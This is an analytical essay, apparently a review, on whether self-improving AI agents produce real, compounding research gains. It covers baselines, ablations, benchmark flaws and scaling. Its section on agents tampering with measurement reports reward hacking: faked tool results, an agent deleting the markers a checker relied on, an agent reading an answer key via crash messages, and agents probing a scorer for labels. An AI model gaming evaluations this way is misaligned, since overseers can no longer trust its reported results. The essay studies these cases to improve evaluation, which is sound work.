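The human record kept improving too. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers the later set of 153 runs, in which Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7 per cent of the gap to the human record. Plushcap's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a summary of that work, puts the starting point at 3,290 steps and the claimed human record at 2,600. Fable 5's best result was 2,726 steps, which would have closed 188 per cent of the gap to the May human record of 2,990. The percentage therefore depends as much on how hard people have recently worked on the problem as on what the agent did.

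### What beating a weak baseline is worth

Human researchers also beat imperfect baselines, and much of what they find that way is useful. If a company's training program is badly tuned, an agent that fixes it saves money, even if someone else could have fixed it. The agent may also save labour, because somebody has to choose the settings and ranges before a method like TPE can start. Work on an easy baseline can still produce an important discovery. The Muon optimiser came with the third NanoGPT record, when many simple improvements remained, and developers later used it to train large models such as Kimi K2.

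A well-measured win over a weak baseline supports the first claim on the claim ladder, that the gain is real, but not the second, that the agent caused it. A well-tuned baseline is especially important to forecasters because AI companies have used automated tuning for years, so its effects are already part of the rate of progress that forecasters observe. A gain that TPE could have found for the same money is therefore little reason to expect progress to speed up. If the agent's advantage is that it needs no human set-up, the relevant measure is the working hours it saves, which benchmark scores do not capture.

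The main experiments differ considerably in how well their baselines were tuned. The Self-Improving Coding Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine started from weak baselines. Some of their gains came from line-by-line editing, which other coding agents already had and a competent engineer would have added early. AIDE² had a stronger baseline, Weco's human-built production agent, and its final version did at least as well on all four held-out benchmarks. This is reasonable evidence that the loop can match or exceed careful human work on a scaffold. Having the same outer agent write 99 independent rewrites of the original would test whether building each rewrite on the last helped.

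## What else could have produced the gain?

Even if a gain holds up with new seeds and against a well-tuned baseline, it can come from a different part of the system than the one its inventors credit. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt wrote that researchers often changed several things at once and then credited an interesting change, such as a new network design, when the gain came from better-tuned settings. They called for proper ablations, which are especially hard to do for self-improving agents because a run can accept many changes, each written on top of the last.

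### Why removing one part at a time can mislead

Suppose the puzzle agent's final scaffold adds two features. The agent runs its code before submitting it, and it can make a second attempt if the first one fails. The features work best together, because a second attempt helps little if the agent doesn't know the first one failed. The experimenters test each of the four combinations many times.

| Puzzles solved out of 100 | One attempt | Second attempt allowed |
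|---|---|---|
| Does not run its code | 40 | 41 |
| Runs its code | 42 | 52 |

Running its code and making a second attempt together add 12 points to the agent's score. An ordinary ablation starts from the full version and removes one feature at a time. The score drops by 11 points when the agent can't run its code and by 10 when it has no second attempt. Treating those drops as each feature's share would credit the two features with 21 points, though they added only 12. Adding each feature separately to the original agent gives gains of two points and one point, which leaves nine of the 12 unexplained.

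This is a two-by-two factorial design. The nine points are the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when both features are present (52 − 42 − 41 + 40 = 9).

Features that do much the same job cause the opposite error. An agent might score 40 with neither of two similar search tools, 50 with either one and 52 with both. Removing either tool lowers the score by only two points, so each looks nearly useless, but removing both lowers it by 12.

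Factorial designs require many runs. An interaction combines four averages, while a simple difference combines two, so estimating the interaction equally precisely takes twice as many runs per combination, or four times as many in total. The number of combinations also doubles with each accepted change, reaching 1,024 for ten changes. Experimenters can test a balanced selection of the combinations or treat related changes as one bundle.

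### Other explanations for a gain

Six other causes could account for much of the gain in a self-improvement experiment.

| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| A stronger language model | Run the old and new scaffolds on the same models. |
| More computing time or more attempts | Give the old version the same budget for each task. |
| People's design of the outer loop | Keep the loop's rules but have a fixed agent do the editing. |
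| The wording of the instructions | Use the same instructions for both versions, and try several paraphrases. |
| Answers in the training data | Use tasks written after the model's training data ends. |
| A flawed or gamed evaluator | Have people or independent tests check both versions' work. |

The choice of language model can matter more than everything the loop does. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search on Polyglot used o3-mini for the test tasks. Zhang and colleagues later ran the starting agent and the evolved agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so we can compare both agents on both models.

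| Score on all of Polyglot | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |

Changing only the model raised the starting agent's score by 17.8 points, slightly more than the 16.5 points that the 80-iteration search added with o3-mini. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold added 1.3 points, so most of the changes the search found seem to have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini. The scaffold from the SWE-bench run, however, helped the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet even more than the model it had evolved with.

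Extra computation may explain part of the SWE-bench gain, since some of the evolved agents make several attempts at a task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their better agents cost more to run than the starting agent, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. A fair control would be the starting agent with the same number of attempts and the same way of choosing between them. This objection applies less to the Self-Improving Coding Agent, because its average cost per problem fell as its score rose.

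People also contribute through the outer loop. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, they designed the archive, the formula for choosing parents and the staged tests. They also wrote the prompt for the model that proposes improvements, and that prompt includes design advice, such as making tools general enough to work on any code repository.

Training data is a particular concern for SWE-bench Verified because its tasks come from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its tasks or solutions in training. Both versions of the agent use the same model, so contamination would explain a gain from a new scaffold only if that scaffold were better at eliciting memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues chose Polyglot partly because models are less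 likely to have trained on it, and the score there also roughly doubled.

Agents can also find answers while they work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after it found models copying solutions from projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes. Cutting off the network does not prevent this if the history is already in the agent's workspace.

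### How much the wording of instructions matters

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (November 2026) measured the effect of a one-paragraph statement of values, about 135 words long, in an agent's instruction file. The agent, Claude Opus 5, improved a program over 15 sessions. Under the "openness" statement, it was told to favour bold changes, such as a new algorithm, over small adjustments. Under the "conservation" statement, it was told to take the smallest and best-verified step. Two other statements stressed beating the standing record and serving everyone the work reaches.

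One control was a sentence telling the agent that it had no inherent values, and the other was a placebo paragraph about evening light, birdsong and weather. The model, tasks and time limits were the same throughout, and the researchers scored the final programs on data kept outside the agent's workspace.

On a problem from a programming contest, the openness runs averaged 571,927 points and the conservation runs 511,544. All ten openness runs beat all ten conservation runs. The two controls scored almost the same, at 550,220 with no values and 549,616 with the placebo. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, the same model scored 549,790 by refining its own answer 16 times. Switching from the conservation paragraph to the openness paragraph therefore changed the score much more than switching from plain self-refinement to the improvement loop without values, although the loop cost less.

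The effect was smaller across all six tasks but still clear. A run with openness had roughly a 69 per cent chance of beating a run with no values, compared with about 37 per cent for a run with conservation. The placebo made no detectable difference overall. It scored significantly lower than no values in the game 2048, but one or two of the 30 comparisons of final scores should cross the 5 per cent threshold by luck.

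The researchers also rewrote the openness statement in terms of rules, outcomes or character while trying to preserve its meaning. All three versions scored lower than the original, two of them significantly. The advantage of openness over conservation disappeared on Claude Haiku, the weakest model tested.

Wording mattered more when the agent had more freedom. In the game 2048, the averages for the different statements spanned 1.81 standard deviations when the agent could rewrite the whole program, but 0.70 when it could only tune a fixed game engine. Experiments in which agents rewrite their own scaffolds give them a lot of freedom, so a measured difference between two such methods could easily come from their prompts.

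### The Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations

Zhang and colleagues tested two parts of their method by removing one at a time. In the version without self-improvement, the original agent did all the editing, even when better agents entered the archive. In the version without open-ended exploration, each agent edited itself, but the system had no archive and always built on the newest agent that could still edit code.

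Ding and colleagues used the released archive to find how many tasks each SWE-bench score was based on. The scores fill three of the four cells in a two-by-two table.

| Best agent's score on SWE-bench | No archive | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent does all the editing | no run | 39% (23 of 59) |
| Each agent edits itself | 23% (14 of 60) | 50% (100 of 200) |

The effect of self-improvement is the gap between 50 and 39 per cent, or 11 points. If each score comes from an independent sample of tasks, the standard error of the gap is

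√(0.50 × 0.50/200 + 0.39 × 0.61/59) ≈ 0.073,

or about 7 points. The gap is therefore 1.5 standard errors, and luck alone would produce one at least that large about 13 per cent of the time. On Polyglot the gap was 10 points, 38 against 28 per cent, with a standard error of about 9. Pooling the two benchmarks gives a gap of 10.6 points with a standard error of 5.7, which is suggestive but still short of the usual threshold of two standard errors.

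Removing the archive had a much clearer effect, a gap of 27 points, or about four standard errors. On Polyglot, the version without an archive ended at 14 per cent, where it had started. But this version also has no way to abandon a bad change, because it builds on the newest working agent even if the latest change lowered the score. Its failure shows that a loop needs some selection by score, and a simple rule of keeping a change only if it raises the score would provide that without an archive.

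Zhang and colleagues also ran a "greedy" version that always builds on the best agent so far, as the Self-Improving Coding Agent does. The greedy version scored 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench and 30.0 per cent on Polyglot, so the archive's advantage over greedy selection is about 10 points and 8 points respectively. This advantage is roughly as uncertain as the effect of self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-improvement and the archive are both essential. The results give some support to that conclusion, but there is still a real possibility that either one adds little.

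The table has no result for a run in which the original agent does all the editing without an archive. The score in that run might have stayed at its starting value of 20 per cent. Self-editing would then add only 3 points without an archive but 11 with one, an interaction of 8 points between self-editing and the archive. Testing this would require a fourth run.

The full system also cost more, at about $22,000 for a SWE-bench run compared with $10,000 for either ablation. Roughly $6,500 of the difference paid for extra testing, because eight of the full system's agents each ran 140 more tasks to complete the 200-task test, at about $350 per 60 tasks. The full system also produced more working agents. Of its 80 new agents, 41 could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 when the original agent did the editing. This is some evidence that the agents that edited themselves were better editors,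 but the version without an archive also produced only 26 working agents, even though its agents edited themselves.

The comparison would be much more informative if all the agents were scored on the same tasks. The full system's best agent was scored on 200 tasks, but its rivals were scored on about 60 because neither reached the 40 per cent needed for the longer test. Some of the 11-point gap may come from a difference in difficulty between those 60 tasks and the other 140.

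Testing both agents on the same tasks also reduces the noise, because any task that both solve or both fail drops out of the comparison. Suppose the first agent solves 30 of 60 tasks and the second solves 23, with ten tasks solved only by the first and three only by the second. The standard error of the difference is then about 6 percentage points, compared with 9 if each agent had been tested on a separate set of 60 tasks. The released archive includes results for each task, so anyone could make this comparison without running a new search.

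The second change is to repeat the searches, because the standard error of 7 points leaves out the variation between them. If that variation is as small on SWE-bench as on Polyglot, where the standard deviation was 2.3 points, including it raises the standard error to about 8 points. Running the full system and the version without self-improvement three times each would cost about $96,000.

### When passing the tests is not enough

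All of these scores count a task as solved if the agent passes the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined that assumption by asking four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes). The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one when they decided whether they would accept it.

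Maintainers disagree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68 per cent of these, which METR used as the baseline. If maintainers accept 34 per cent of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted score is 50 per cent. Even after adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Maintainers' scores were on average 24 points lower than the automatic tests' scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Some rejected changes were just badly written, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem.

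METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their changes after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

A gain from self-improvement could survive strict review. If maintainers rejected half of the passing patches from both the starting and the evolved Darwin Gödel Machine agents, the score would rise from 10 to 25 per cent instead of from 20 to 50. The gain in percentage points would halve, but the evolved agent would still score 2.5 times as high as the starting one. This relative gain would shrink only if the evolved agent had learned to pass the tests in ways that reviewers dislike, and finding that out requires reviewing patches from both agents.

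The tests can also be wrong in the other direction. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder, the flawed tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading.

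Broken tasks can make real gains look smaller. If 30 per cent of the tasks had tests that no correct solution could pass, an agent that improved from 30 to 50 per cent on the other tasks would appear to improve from 21 to 35 per cent overall. Broken tasks can also create false gains in an improvement loop, which will keep any edit that happens to pass a faulty test. Running the tests again would not reveal either problem, because a faulty test can give the same result every time.

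### Agents that tamper with the measurement

Zhang and colleagues documented a clear case of reward hacking in the Darwin Gödel Machine, in an experiment separate from the main runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes invented tool results, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running any tool. The researchers gave the loop the task of fixing this. Their scaffold recorded real tool calls with special markers, and a checking program searched for those markers in the model's own text. Markers there would show that the model was imitating a call.

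One agent earned the perfect score of 2.0 after only two rewrites. It had removed the code that recorded the markers the checker looked for, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checker found none. Another agent reached 1.67 with honest improvements, but a rule that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have selected the one that cheated.

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for such edits in the released runs of several systems. In one example, a large and mostly harmless change includes two lines that overwrite the recorded accuracy with 1.0. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, audited every iteration and flagged at least one edit in 63.1 per cent of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations and 73.6 per cent of those of HyperAgents, a later system whose improvement procedure is also editable. For AFlow, which searches for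 better workflows, it flagged 18.3 per cent of iterations. Some flagged edits persisted for dozens of iterations, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's final best agents contained an average of 3.5 flagged edits.

These figures do not mean that the agents cheated in most iterations, because Wang and colleagues count incomplete records and results credited to the wrong version as tampering, whether or not the edit raised the score. The auditor also made mistakes in a test with planted edits, finding 74.9 per cent of the tampering and wrongly flagging 6.3 per cent of the harmless edits. At that rate, an iteration with ten harmless edits would have a 48 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The true chance is probably lower, because the researchers designed the planted harmless edits to resemble tampering.

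There is also direct evidence that tampering did not produce the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50 per cent score on SWE-bench. The system removed any edits to test files before grading a patch, and the score held up when Ding and colleagues reran the stored patches. They also ran 59 accepted patches without their changes to other files that could affect the tests, such as configuration files. Fifty-three still passed, and the other six had also failed when rerun with those changes. The check was small, with one run per patch, so it cannot rule out manipulation elsewhere in the archive.

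The fall in AIDE²'s reward-hacking rate shows that more optimisation does not always bring more cheating. Agents can also mislead without tampering with the evaluator. In InnovationEval, agents reran nearly identical experiments and used the higher scores.

### How far the defences go

Hidden tests keep an agent from writing code to fit them only if no information about them leaks. In *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Bhavsar describes an agent in the Meta-Agent Challenge benchmark that built a solver designed to crash, then read the answer key in the error messages and submitted it. The Darwin Gödel Machine leaked test information by design, showing the private tests for failed tasks to the model that proposed improvements. The gain on a second benchmark makes this leak a less likely explanation for the improvement, because knowing one benchmark's tests would not help much on another.

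Experimenters can also keep the evaluator out of the agent's reach. In the experiment on values, the researchers restored the protected instructions before each session and scored the saved programs separately after the run. The evaluator's inputs need protecting too. The agent that removed the markers could still change the records that the checking program relied on, even though it had no access to the program itself. The researchers had hidden the program because agents cheated more often when they could see it.

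Human reviewers can notice faults that no test covers, but their judgements are noisy, as the 68 per cent acceptance rate for human-written changes shows. Reviewing every version in a long run would also take too much time. Reviewing only the first and last is more practical. On 100 tasks, that would mean at most 200 patches, fewer than METR's maintainers reviewed.

Language models can audit more of the run at lower cost. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 86.7 per cent of the planted tampering, more than any other general-purpose model Wang and colleagues tested, and wrongly flagged 9.3 per cent of the harmless edits. That is accurate enough to help people decide which changes to read first, but not to certify a run as clean, because a single missed edit can be enough to fake a score.

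## Do gains on small tasks carry over to frontier models and open-ended research?

Most of the main experiments used small training programs and tasks that a computer can score, where testing takes few resources. In frontier research, AI companies train models with far more computing power, and their researchers often have to work out what to measure before they can improve it. A real gain on a small task, even one shown in a well-controlled experiment, may therefore be of little use to them.

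### How an advantage changes with size

The loss of a language model is its error in predicting text. For any one training method, the loss falls fairly predictably as training compute grows, towards a floor set by how unpredictable text is. Researchers often describe the part of the loss above the floor as

R = a × C^(−b),

where C is the compute, a sets the height of the curve and b sets how fast it falls. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve is a straight line. A new method has its own line. If the two lines are parallel, the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every size. If the new line starts lower but is less steep, the advantage shrinks until the lines cross. If the new line is steeper, the advantage grows, and the new method may even look worse at first.

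The table shows invented examples of the last two cases. The baseline has a = 2.00 and b = 0.100. The change whose gain fades has a = 1.90 and b = 0.095, and the change whose gain grows has a = 2.04 and b = 0.105.

| Compute, relative to the small run | Baseline loss above the floor | With the change that fades | With the change that grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
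| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

In the small run, the first change matches the baseline with 40 per cent less compute. At a million times that size, it needs about 20 per cent more than the baseline. The second change does roughly the reverse. An improvement loop that tests only small models would keep the first and reject the second.

A difference of 5 per cent in slope is enough to produce this result, and it would be very hard to detect in a few noisy small runs. Testing at a second size helps, but the sizes need to be far apart. The changes from Karpathy's autoresearch gave an 11 per cent gain on a model twice as deep, which shows that they still help after a small increase in size but is weak evidence that they would help a frontier model.

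### How much past progress depended on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the older versions needed to reach the same loss. Together, the changes they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. With published estimates for changes they had not tested, the total was still less than a hundredfold.

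Much of the missing gain appeared in experiments that trained models of different sizes. An LSTM, an older type of network, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating both trends to 2023 training budgets gives the early Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data adds a factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. The remaining changes add a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the gains multiply.

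Most of the other changes, such as new activation functions and learning-rate schedules, saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested. Many of the changes that agents make to small training programs are of this kind, so they may well carry over. But such changes were a minor part of past progress, and their benefits overlap. Together, the changes that Gundlach and colleagues measured, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a 7.9-fold improvement, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7-fold.

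Like any other small-scale result, the 352-fold figure needs caution. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, so the estimate extends two fitted lines far beyond the data. Better settings for the LSTM could also narrow the gap, as they did in earlier comparisons with newer designs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain when they varied the difference in slopes by 25 per cent either way. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who produced the 22,000-fold estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, had instead found from published results that changes in slope contributed very little.

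In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues side with Gundlach's team and work out an extreme case. If A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute, they set capability equal to

min(A, T) × T.

When A is 100 and T is 10, doubling A has no effect, while doubling T quadruples capability. In such a world, a sudden improvement in algorithms from automated research would have little effect until companies had built enough computing power to use it. But the economists also offer another explanation for the historical pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they were looking for them as their compute grew. If so, the past is a poor guide to what agents could find with a fixed amount of compute.

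### Discoveries that reached large models

The Muon optimiser was developed on small models, in the NanoGPT speedrun, and later spread to large ones. It reshapes each update to a model's weights so that a few directions do not dominate. Nobody had shown that it would work on larger models when Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. They found that it needed weight decay and an adjustment to the size of its updates. With these changes, they estimated that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW, and they used it to train a 16-billion-parameter model. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 also adopted it for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

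It is less clear how much of Muon's advantage carries over to large models. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss, making it 1.11 to 1.18 times as efficient. Wen, Hall and colleagues found a similar gain over a well-tuned AdamW for the best alternative optimizers on their largest models. Muon's adoption shows that developers of large models consider it worth using, but the gain could be anywhere from 10 per cent to a doubling.

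People invented Muon, but an AI system can also find improvements that reach frontier training. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, a code-evolution system it runs on its Gemini models, found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which sped up an important kernel in Gemini by 23 per cent and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve also cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Google Cloud adds that a scheduling method found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

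A faster kernel performs the same calculation as the old one, so it does not change the loss curve, and its benefit cannot fade as that of a change to the training method can. The gain is limited by the kernel's share of training time. For a 23 per cent speed-up to save 1 per cent of the total, the kernel must have taken about 5 per cent of it. Even an infinitely fast replacement would have saved only that 5 per cent. The speed-ups reported in kernel benchmarks, including Recursive's, need the same conversion to show how much they would reduce the cost of training a model.

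### From a small testbed to a production model

Anthropic has tried to take an agent's discovery from small models to its own production system. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model when the only labels available come from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future one, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers scored each method by the "performance gap recovered",

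PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score),

where the ceiling is the score of the strong model when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 80, a student that scores 75 has a PGR of 0.75.

The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, each in its own sandbox, and shared findings through a forum. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

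The comparison with human researchers favors the agents, which could invent new methods and had far more working hours, while the researchers tuned existing methods. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring system as often as they liked, and some used tricks the team had not anticipated. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best, and others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

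People also contributed by giving each agent a different research direction. In a second run without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. They progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score.

Tests on other data are therefore more informative than the 0.97. The team applied two of the agents' ideas to checking mathematical answers and computer code, retuning the settings but not changing the methods. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, apparently because it relied on the untrained student's judgements, which were much weaker on code.

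The team then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method uses the strong model's predictions to estimate how likely each weak label is to be correct, then trains on the corrected labels. It had achieved a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. On Sonnet 4, the best configuration raised the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The experiment tested one method on one dataset, and its result, which was within the noise, doesn't rule out a modest gain. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they elicited the strong model's preferences poorly, because they tried only the simplest way of asking for them. They also expect errors in the other direction, since ideas that used reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. Still, this is the most direct test so far of whether an agent's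 research idea transfers to a production model, and the idea produced no measurable gain.

### Research without a score to raise

The weak-to-strong agents always had a number to improve. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It recommends such systems when researchers can frame safety work as optimising one number or a few. Even with numbers to optimise, the team routinely investigated why results on held-out measures lagged behind those AlphaEvolve was optimising.

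Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions with no such number. They found two teams with unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers, and asked each team to write its paper's central question for an agent without hinting at an answer. One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate because the data have shifted. The teams then reviewed the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading AI conference.

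Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 for model fees, and separate GPU credits. The personality paper scored 2 ("reject") on a scale from 1 to 6, and the data-shift paper scored 1 ("strong reject").

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software fault. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents did worse when those ideas did not work at once. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The data-shift agent discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours, based on small or artificial tests, and did not change direction in the remaining 110 hours. In its paper, it argued that the model's internals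 offer no useful signal, which its reviewer called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

Each agent could also send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

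After pilot runs, the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the agents' scaffold. This task resembled the outer agent's job in AIDE², but had no automatic score to show which edits helped. Fable 5 made broad changes based on a single run, and none seemed to address the main problems.

Two rejections are too few to estimate a success rate. If agents could produce an acceptable paper half the time, two attempts would still both fail one time in four. There was no human control, and the original authors had spent months on their papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. A software fault reset one agent 14 times and the other five times, and neither had the option of reporting that it had found no answer. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is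 imminent.

The logs are stronger evidence than the two scores because they show how the agents failed. To check whether the scaffold was to blame, the team gave the data-shift question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. It also ran weak experiments and made no new contribution, though unlike the other agents it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. The team could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results describe agents as of mid-2026.

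### Hard problems with a clear score

Agents can still do poorly on tasks with a clear measure of success. For *ResearchGym* (2026), Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan took five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. They kept each paper's data, tests and older methods but removed the new method, then asked an agent running on GPT-5 to beat the older ones. The agent made three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 in model fees per attempt.

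The agent beat the strongest older method in only one of 15 attempts, and on average it completed 26.5 per cent of the sub-tasks. The successful attempt was on explaining a model's predictions from data that change over time. It scored 0.589 on one measure, well above the published method's 0.463, but 0.525 on a second measure, below even the older method's 0.573.

To test whether limited budgets were the cause, the team gave the best attempt at each task another 12 hours and $10, but this brought no improvement. The team also described the missing method's main idea to the agent, and the results still fell short of the older methods. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out ideas was a bigger obstacle than finding them. Epoch AI later saw a similar problem in InnovationEval, when a model failed to match a paper it had been given. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, by contrast,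 handled the engineering and failed on judgement. They used a newer model and had 300 times as much money for model fees, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

Both ResearchGym and the weak-to-strong project found that agents working without guidance explore a narrow range of ideas. In more than 20 attempts at one ResearchGym task, agents gave their methods different names but followed the same basic approach. Running many copies of an agent may therefore add less variety than one would expect from the number of copies.

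One success in 15 is compatible with a true success rate of 0.2 to 32 per cent, and the uncertainty is greater than that range suggests because the 15 attempts covered only five tasks. The tasks were also demanding. On one, the published method had raised the score only from 84.4 to 85.35. The $10 budget is small, and GPT-5 dates from 2025. The team found similar weaknesses in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, but those models are also several generations old.

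RSI Bench, which Scale AI released on December 2, 2026, covers current models and many more tasks. About 60 AI researchers contributed its 45 problems, which come from ten areas of AI development (Yi and Gosai, 2026, *Introducing RSI Bench*). The agent starts each task with a working baseline and up to 12 hours on an H100, a powerful GPU, or the equivalent on several. It can check its progress on a validation script, but its score comes from a hidden test. A score of 0 matches the baseline and 100 is the theoretical best. If the baseline solves 11 per cent of problems and the agent's version solves 74 per cent, the agent has closed 71 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

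Scale gave 13 models three attempts at each task. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing an average of 29.7 per cent of the gap, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4 per cent. The agents made real progress on infrastructure and on post-training, the stage after pre-training that refines a model's behaviour, but no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent on pre-training tasks. Yi and Gosai report that agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts.

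The hidden test and repeated attempts make this a better-controlled result than most positive ones. But the percentages are hard to interpret, because the theoretical best may be unattainable, and a score of 6 per cent could then be a large advance. Suppose a pre-training task has a baseline loss of 3.0 and counts a loss of zero as perfect, although no method can get below 1.9, the floor that Gundlach and colleagues use. An agent that lowers the loss to 2.8 closes less than 7 per cent of the gap to zero, but it cuts the loss above the floor from 1.1 to 0.9. On the invented baseline curve above, the baseline method would need about seven times as much compute to do the same.

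Scale also included only tasks that were still hard for frontier models, which partly explains the low scores. The announcement gives no score for human researchers with the same 12 hours, so we can't tell whether 29.7 is better or worse than an expert would score. The figures may also become outdated quickly, since GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9.

### What each side infers

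Wen, Qiu and colleagues infer that automated research is already practical wherever a computer can grade the outcome. They think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing metrics that agents can optimize without overfitting. They also question whether agents need good research taste, since trying a diverse enough set of ideas might work as well. If they are right, people could speed up research by turning more of it into problems a computer can score, and agents' failures on open-ended questions would matter less.

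Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the researchers behind the open-ended study, disagree in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They expect agents to make quick progress on problems such as efficiency, where success is easy to verify, but they do not think this will lead to broad recursive self-improvement or explosive progress. They cite Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that stay slow limit how fast the whole can go. If agents do half of the work 100 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If agents speed up 90 per cent of the work by the same factor, it goes about nine times as fast.

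Yi and Gosai conclude from RSI Bench that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. They hypothesize that agents would need to be proficient at tasks like those in the benchmark to achieve it. Under the definition used here, the process could begin with agents that are mediocre at most research, as long as their contributions made the next agents better at contributing. Low scores make a strong version of the process less likely but don't rule out a weak one.

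The disagreement over Amdahl's law depends on how much of frontier research consists of improving well-defined measures. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. AI companies could help settle the question by recording how much of their researchers' time goes to this kind of work, and how that share changes as agents take on more of it.

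## Is there evidence that the gains compound?

The last claim on the ladder, that gains compound, requires each version of the agent to improve things more than the version before it did. An agent could double the efficiency of frontier training and still be no better at finding the next improvement.

### The test for compounding

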